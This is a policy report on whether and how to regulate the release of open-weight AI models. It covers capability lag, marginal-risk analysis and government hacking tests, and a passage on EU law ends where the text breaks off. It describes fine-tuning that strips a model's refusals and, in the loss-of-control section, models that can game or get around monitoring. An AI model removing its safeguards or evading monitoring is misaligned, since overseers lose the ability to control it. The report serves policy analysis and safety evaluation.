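# Regulating the release of open-weight AI models worldwide, and the alternatives to regulation

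## What is an open-weight model, and who releases them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone may download and run on their own computers. The downloaded file contains the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine what it does. *Open Language Models*, a lecture given at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), begins its timeline of important open-weight releases with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Developers in China, the United States, France and elsewhere have since published dozens more. The developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, keep the weights and let other people use the models over the internet.

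Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so governments have begun to ask whether the law should limit which weights developers may publish. In this report, regulation means binding law on release, such as a ban, a licence or a test that a model must pass before publication. Alternatives are any other measures that could lower the risk, including staged release, safeguards trained into the model, voluntary standards, the rules of sites that host model files, and better defences in society at large. Testing a model before release therefore counts as regulation only when the law requires it.

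### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for each possible next token. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers run the model on a passage of text, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They do this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights to teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and decline certain requests.

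Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, with far fewer examples and at a small fraction of the original training cost. A hospital can use it to teach a model the vocabulary of radiology, and a malicious user can use it to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The files that hold a model's weights are large but portable. V4-Flash-0731, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 304 billion weights and takes up 167 gigabytes (Willison, 2026), small enough to fit on a cheap external drive. The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, so at the same precision it would take up about 1.5 terabytes. A file that size is easy to copy, but the model is hard to run because its weights have to sit in fast memory spread over many data-centre chips. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev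 and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

That barrier does not last long for any given level of ability. In August 2026 Willison noted that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion weights, scored one point below GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, on a widely used index of general ability. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year.

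### What changes when the user holds the file

Someone who uses a closed model sends text to the developer's server and gets text back. The developer can log the exchange, filter it, close the account, quickly fix a weakness for all users or withdraw the model. The developer has none of these controls when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Other companies also offer open-weight models on their servers. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, a German-language comparison table from a benchmarking company, lists 22 firms that host Kimi K3.1 Pro. A host may add filters, but a customer who dislikes them can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

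The debate over release turns on three properties of a published file.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model. This makes open weights useful for languages and trades that the developer never considered, but it also lets people remove safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone with the weights.

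The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use it. As Tse and colleagues point out, this means the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful act back to a user. The same privacy that makes attackers harder to catch also lets a clinic keep its patients' records on site.

A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. A developer that waits loses some months but can still publish later. Once it publishes, it has to accept every future use of the file, including uses that depend on fine-tuning methods or companion tools that nobody has invented yet. This is a reason for care before release, though it does not by itself show that a particular model is dangerous.

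### Open weights and open source

Newspapers and companies often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Software is open source when people can get its source code and may use, change and share it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and data, and most developers publish neither. Lambert puts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM in the open-weight group. His open-source group is smaller and mostly non-commercial: EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the groups because Nvidia releases much but not all of the training data.

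Two organizations have tried to define the terms. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the accepted definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models meet this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required information about data. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework instead sorts models into three classes. The lowest covers weights with basic documentation, the middle adds the code for training and testing, and the top adds the data and the research record.

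Open-weight models also differ in their licences, which Epoch AI classes as unrestricted, restricted or non-commercial. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is unrestricted, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is restricted.

Openness is therefore a matter of degree, but the degree affects the benefits more than the risks. Without the training data and code, outsiders cannot repeat the training or check what went into it, so a model released only as weights is less useful to science than OLMo. The three properties above require only the weights. A model released only as weights is as easy to modify as a fully open one, and neither can be recalled.

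### Who publishes the strongest weights, and why

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. In early December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which compares models across years, and Tencent's Hy4 was second at 326. Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was third at 323, after Amazon published its weights on December 1. The other large Chinese publishers are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outside China, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Google and Nvidia have the Gemma and Nemotron series, respectively, and the French company Mistral has published weights since 2023.

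Many of these companies publish some models and sell access to others. Google keeps its Gemini models, which are stronger than the ones it publishes, on its own servers. Alibaba published a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights in July 2025, but two months later it withheld the weights of the larger Qwen3-Max.

Training a large model costs a great deal, and a company's reasons for giving one away depend partly on how it earns money. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia sells chips, so both gain when more people run models, whoever made them. Moonshot sells access to its own hosted copy of the models it publishes. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a price of $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 in July, compared with $4 for its predecessor, K2.6. For a lab some months behind the leaders, publishing a model also attracts attention and outside developers, and the lab could not have charged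 top prices for the model anyway. Foreign customers who would never send data to a server in Beijing may also be willing to run a Beijing lab's model locally.

Z.ai, which publishes the weights of frontier models, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. The benefits it lists include wider adoption, cheaper development for others, competition with a few dominant firms, and a share in AI for countries outside the leading group. Because Z.ai has an interest in open release, the list can be read as the company's reasons for releasing weights.

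States also have reason to want open-weight models, because a government that holds the weights does not depend on a foreign company that might raise its prices, change the model or cut off access. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code together.

None of these motives is permanent. Meta, whose Llama models did most to start the practice, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-run future of open models as a question of economics more than of ability. If that is right, the supply of frontier weights depends on the business plans of perhaps ten companies, and could shrink even if no law restricts it.

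### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It matters for policy because it is roughly how long policymakers have to prepare before people can use that ability without the developer's controls.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Progress Index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

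Open models seem to lag further behind on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, placed GLM-5.3, the best open model at the time, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

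These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Part of the difference is subject matter, because the same model can lag by different amounts on different tasks. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on a general index, which is close to AISI's figure for short cyber tasks and about half the figure for long attacks. Timing accounts for more of the difference. The lag grows by one day every day and then drops when a new open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later. Both cybersecurity estimates predate its release.

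The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the definition of "catching up". Epoch AI compared their general ability day by day from January to May 2026 and found that open models were an average of four months behind. It counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag in the same data rose to six months.

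Most of the known biases make the lag between open and closed models look too short. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, which suggests that their developers tune them to the public ones. Laboratories also hold unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, which would make the lag look too long. A fair estimate of the lag in late 2026 is three to six months in general ability and around half a year in cybersecurity. Neither figure is a forecast, and AISI warned in July that it could not tell from its result whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made that April.

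### Training compute as a yardstick

Lawmakers need a way to say which models a rule covers before anyone has tested them, and several have chosen training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. The usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

For each training token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more. Only the weights used for that token, called active weights, count, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, matching the figure in Epoch AI's table of models.

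Training compute is attractive as a regulatory threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it becomes a less reliable measure of ability over time. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many, yet it is far more capable, scoring 148 on Epoch's index against 126 for the original GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 exceeds and Kimi K2.5 does not.

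Better data and methods explain part of this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that progress comes increasingly from work done after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This extra computation happens when somebody uses the model, so it is not counted in the training total. Outsiders also often do not know the training total. Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative and gives none for Kimi K2.6, so a regulator who relied on a training-compute threshold would need the developer to disclose the figure.

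## How much risk does releasing a model's weights add?

A model that can explain how a computer virus works adds little danger if a web search already turns up the same explanation. Researchers therefore try to estimate a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that this is the right way to judge open release. People who use the measure still reach very different answers, often because they compare a release with different baselines.

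### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They based it on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out how someone might attack a computer system. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources.
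2. Describe the existing risk, which is how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal (such as penalties for distributing abusive images).
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
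6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies, each on a different misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot on its own show that open-weight models add risk.

Kapoor and colleagues' biological example is a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, which considers an untrained person who tries to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The study defines the threat clearly but does not examine how such a person would fare without a model, or compare the model's answers with what is already on the internet. It mentions some existing barriers, such as the small number of people with the necessary skills, but leaves out controls on raw materials and on machines that make DNA. It proposes legal liability and insurance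 as new defences but gives no evidence that they would work. Kapoor and colleagues cite two other studies, both from 2024, in which language models gave no significant help beyond internet access, and they suggest that information may not be the main barrier to an attack. So in early 2024 nobody had shown either that there was an added biological risk or that it was negligible.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps themselves for cybersecurity. The threat is attackers, from lone hackers to states, using a model to find flaws in software automatically. Attackers had automatic tools for this long before language models. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open-weight model this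 way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because programmers routinely look for flaws in code and a model's developer cannot easily tell which customers are malicious. They rated the added risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

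Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it cannot cover misuses that nobody has thought of. It also does not settle who bears the burden of proof. When evidence is missing, someone who thinks developers should be free to publish unless others can show harm will be reassured, while someone who starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release will worry.

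### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk directly before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal rates miss the main danger, because a determined attacker will change the model before using it. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as they could.

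The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general ability.

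They then trained it to improve at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised searching the web, answered questions from specialist datasets, and looked for errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text.

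Wallace and colleagues compared the biology model with three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk, the level at which, in biology, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The version of o3 in the biology tests did not refuse requests, so it represented what an attacker could use after bypassing the public version's safeguards.

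In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the three other internal tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but mostly by small margins. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols, and no better than any of the three open-weight models it was compared with on long written answers about biological threats. It was clearly ahead only on a new test of troubleshooting real laboratory procedures. In four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. It fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

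In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Most failures happened because the models managed their time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because of anything specific to hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

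Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. OpenAI was judging its own product, but Wallace and colleagues describe the study's weaknesses openly. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstate gpt-oss's lead over them. They may also understate what a better-prepared attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not retrain the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

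The cybersecurity half has a larger gap. It compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it cannot show whether gpt-oss improved on the open-weight models hackers already had. Later figures from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggest that it did. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5. On CVE-Bench, which uses real software flaws, the scores were 42.2 and 36.0.

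A small increase in risk can also bring a model close to a worrying level. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the top-scoring open and closed models on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance.

### What later models have changed

The cybersecurity results for gpt-oss are now out of date. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The model completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It was weaker at writing exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Given 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never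 managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 on average.

By December, an open-weight model had matched a closed model to which Anthropic restricts access. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Neither model got through the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models have done so. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. With so few attempts, the counts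 show only that the two models performed about equally. The networks also had no human defenders, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company.

How much risk Kimi K3.1 Pro adds depends heavily on the baseline. It adds almost nothing to what AI can already do with Mythos 5, but most attackers cannot count on having Mythos 5, because Anthropic limits who may use it and tries to block dangerous requests. Kimi adds a good deal to the tools that attackers could already use freely. Wallace and colleagues could reasonably use o3 as a baseline because OpenAI sold it to the public and people could get around its refusals. The strongest closed models become less useful as a baseline for open release as developers guard them more tightly. Zhang argues more generally that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, and that analysts often struggle to agree on one.

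An open-weight model can also add risk indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may study one to find weaknesses in similar closed models, and the developers of those closed models cannot monitor or limit this probing as they could if it were done on their own systems.

In biology, the evidence of change comes mainly from closed models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having reached its High level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The same report puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and ChatGPT Agent came out well over a year ago, so the best open-weight models have probably passed the level at which developers began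 to add those safeguards. This is inferred from the timing, because the 2026 government tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro covered only hacking. Still, a finding that gpt-oss added little biological risk in 2025 doesn't show that much stronger models add little in late 2026.

### Recorded misuse and forecast misuse

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is sexual imagery, which comes from image generators rather than language models. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter against sexual content, which users easily got around. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, and found considerable added risk. Before Stable Diffusion's release, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with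 simpler techniques. But people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the tuned version, others can use it without any skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, and the images spread through anonymous or encrypted channels that the police and platforms struggle to monitor.

Synthetic child sexual abuse material raises the same problems. Of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, only the one on this material (by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff) covered all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such images may overwhelm the police who investigate abuse. This evidence, from 2023, shows that open-weight image models add to the harm, but not how large the harm is now.

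Reports of cybercrime are more recent and harder to interpret. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. In August, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to the models on its own servers, so attackers might have had the same help if the weights had stayed private. The groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that accounts of AI-assisted attacks have become more frequent and detailed, but that there is still little systematic data on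 how common and severe AI harms are.

Pandemics started with a model's help and AI-run attacks that cripple a country's infrastructure have been forecast but have not happened. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not occurred, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes slightly too far. Developers have published the weights of dozens of capable models since 2023, and the lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that those models did not make one easy. But it is poor evidence about models with new abilities, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for only about five weeks when AISI published its results.

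Sceptics make a similar argument about closed models. They point out, as Epoch AI reports, that GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair reason to doubt that high test scores lead quickly to disaster, but it is less reassuring about open weights, because OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5 and close the accounts of people who abuse it.

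### Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Supporters of open release often argue that if everyone has a capable model, defenders gain more than attackers. Technology companies made this claim in an open letter in July 2026. The argument is more convincing for software than for disease.

Software defenders have their own source code and network activity records, which an outside attacker usually lacks, so the same model can do more for them. They can also search for flaws before a product goes on sale, and one correction protects everyone who installs it. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders for these reasons, whether the models were open or closed. Open weights have an added benefit for defenders who cannot send sensitive code to another company or cannot get the best closed models. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar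 foreign nationals from using Mythos, but a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The main argument on the other side is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Zhang adds that errors matter more to defenders, because a hospital cannot let an unreliable model change systems that patients depend on, whereas an attacker whose model fails can usually try again. Early expert polling that Zhang cites leans towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Open-weight models may also help attackers by being cheaper to run. In its July tests, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models it tested alongside them.

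None of this evidence measures the actual balance. The polling records opinions, and AISI tested attacks on networks with no active defenders. The balance probably differs between organisations. A large software company that scans its code and releases patches within days may end up safer when everyone has strong models, but a small firm with old, unpatched machines probably will not. Defenders who can use the best closed models also get a head start of some months, if they are ready to use it.

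Defenders can't protect people from a new pathogen as quickly as a software update can protect millions of computers. In its July 2026 reply to the letter, Anthropic said it was concerned that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Its example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

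Attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Compared with experts, gpt-oss was weakest at the troubleshooting that laboratory work requires. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the most effective defences may lie at this physical stage, for example in controls on what people can buy, which work whatever model the attacker has used. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the debate, although it opposes a ban on open weights and wants testing before release to settle the question. Its claim that defenders respond slowly to a new disease is well founded, but its claim that a model could remove most of the attacker's practical difficulties is a forecast, and the gpt-oss study gives it only limited support.

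### How small additions compound

Even if each release adds little, a long series can add a lot. Suppose that every new model raises the risk by 5% over the level just before its release. Each developer can truthfully report a small addition, but after ten releases the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original level, an increase of about 63%. The total is more than ten times 5% because each increase applies to a level that earlier releases have already raised. After twenty releases, the risk is about 2.65 times the original.

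The 5% figure is only an illustration, but the concern is widely shared. Wallace and colleagues, who relied on marginal risk to support the release of gpt-oss, warned that a series of open-weight models could reach dangerous levels without a clear jump from any one of them. They asked developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

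Competition makes the problem worse. If two developers have equally dangerous models and one releases its weights, the other can say that its own release adds almost no risk. Each may release sooner because it expects the other to.

The calculation also assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If better defences cut it by 5% after each 5% rise, the risk ends slightly below where it started. So whether risk accumulates depends on how fast defences improve as well as on how many models are released.

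One way to measure the accumulated rise in risk is to compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, instead of with the latest rival model. But this would hold the newest developer responsible for risk that earlier releases created, and withholding the newest model would not remove that risk. Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether one more release will add risk. Somebody also has to decide whether the combined risk of all the releases is tolerable, which no single developer can do.

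### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control is a separate concern from people misusing a model. It means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their November 2026 framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

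Earlier studies did not look for this evidence. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover as speculative. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether gpt-oss could help improve AI systems, because they judged it far from a dangerous level of that ability.

Anthropic says open weights may increase the risk of alignment problems, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A developer can shut down a hosted model that begins to behave dangerously, but it cannot shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring systems.

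Part of this dispute is about how to classify risks. Tse and colleagues list accidents among the risks of open release. They note that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and that a flaw in one popular base model can spread to many products. One such flaw they cite is an ability to game monitoring after deployment, which other researchers would count as a loss-of-control risk.

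Open release may also reduce the risk of loss of control. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, and it could reveal hidden aims. The most capable models are closed, so a loss of control that depends on extreme ability would probably begin with one of them. So far, the argument that open weights make loss of control more likely is based on a plausible mechanism rather than a recorded event. That mechanism would matter most if researchers discovered a dangerous tendency in a leading open-weight model after its release.

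## What could a rule on releasing weights require, and what do existing laws say?

Nobody can recall published weights, so most of what a rule on releasing them requires has to happen before publication. Rules that legislators have passed or debated range from a duty to publish a safety document to a ban on publishing weights. They also differ in what triggers them, which may be training compute, the model's measured abilities, or the developer's revenue or country. The trigger can matter more than the requirement, since even a strict rule changes little if it doesn't cover the strongest open-weight models.

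### The options, from disclosure to a ban

A disclosure duty is the lightest option. At or before release, the developer must publish what the model is for, how it tested the model and what risks it found, and it must report serious incidents afterwards. Whether the duty applies usually depends on how much compute was used to train the model, and sometimes also on the developer's revenue. Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but a developer that truthfully reports an alarming test result may still release the model.

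A rule could go further and require the developer or an independent tester to measure, before release, whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic proposed this in July 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the duty would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt smaller developers. The firm considers this easier to justify in law than a rule aimed at openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm, not how a company licenses its product. It adds that a rich lab can afford the testing more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone.

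A test has little force unless failing it has consequences. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail. He also rejects the common objection that testing an open-weight model is pointless because criminals will use a copy without its safeguards. He says that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. His reply misses part of the objection, because the host of a closed model can watch for such attempts, unlike the publisher of an open one.

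A better reply is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But if the model must pass in that state, a developer can't pass by adding ordinary refusal training, and the test in effect limits how capable an open-weight model may be. Someone would then have to set that limit and decide whether to measure it against rival models or in absolute terms.

The law also needs a way to identify which developers must test their models when no one has yet measured what those models can do. Training compute can serve as a first screen and a test of ability as the second, although a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have missed Kimi K2.5. A short set of standard benchmarks could catch efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. The British and American institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out, which shows that governments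 can test a foreign open-weight model in advance if its developer cooperates.

Under a liability rule, a developer would have to compensate victims if someone used its model to cause harm that the developer should have foreseen and could have made less likely. The rule would apply only after harm occurred, so it would need neither official approval before release nor a compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya note that there is no precedent on whether publishing a frontier model that later enables a large attack would count as negligence. Victims would also struggle to prove which model the attacker ran, because a model on a private machine leaves no record with its developer. The threat of damages deters only companies that a court can reach and that can pay, and the cost of a pandemic would exceed any lab's assets.

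A safe harbour offers developers legal protection if they meet a standard before release. The protection is usually against negligence claims, so it gives developers little incentive where they do not expect to be sued. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes offering relief from antitrust law instead. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and American labs have asked Congress for relief so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, labs would receive this relief if they committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The aim is to increase the supply of American open-weight models. Labs that do not want antitrust relief would have no obligations, and the offer would give Chinese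 labs no incentive to comply.

Under licensing, a developer must obtain permission before it trains or publishes a model above some threshold, so a regulator that does nothing blocks the release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma warn in *Untangling AI Openness* that some proposed licensing and certification schemes would in practice end the open release of certain frontier models, because open-weight developers could not satisfy them. This is true of a licence that requires monitoring or updates after release, but a developer could satisfy one that depends only on tests done beforehand.

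A ban by country of origin usually restricts buyers and users, because the developer is abroad. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The news site The Record (2026) reports that the chairmen of two House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

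A rule based on a model's country of origin protects the model's users more than potential victims of its misuse. The Manhattan Institute cites government tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and says several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Those are good reasons for a power company to avoid them. But a criminal who wants to attack the company can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the rule doesn't cover an equally capable American model.

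The strictest rule would forbid everyone to publish weights, or at least the weights of any model above a certain level. Neither Anthropic nor MacCarthy supports a general ban, which MacCarthy calls "a terrible idea". Nobel and colleagues note that governments never seriously considered outlawing open-source software in general. They targeted narrow categories, such as strong encryption and tools for copying DVDs, and a US court once barred a developer from publishing DVD-decryption code. A general ban on weights would be much broader because it would cover harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

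### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives open releases a partial exemption and withdraws it from the riskiest models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, has five basic duties:

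- write technical documentation for the authorities;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Offering a download counts as placing a model on the market, so a lab in Beijing has these duties if it makes its weights available in Europe.

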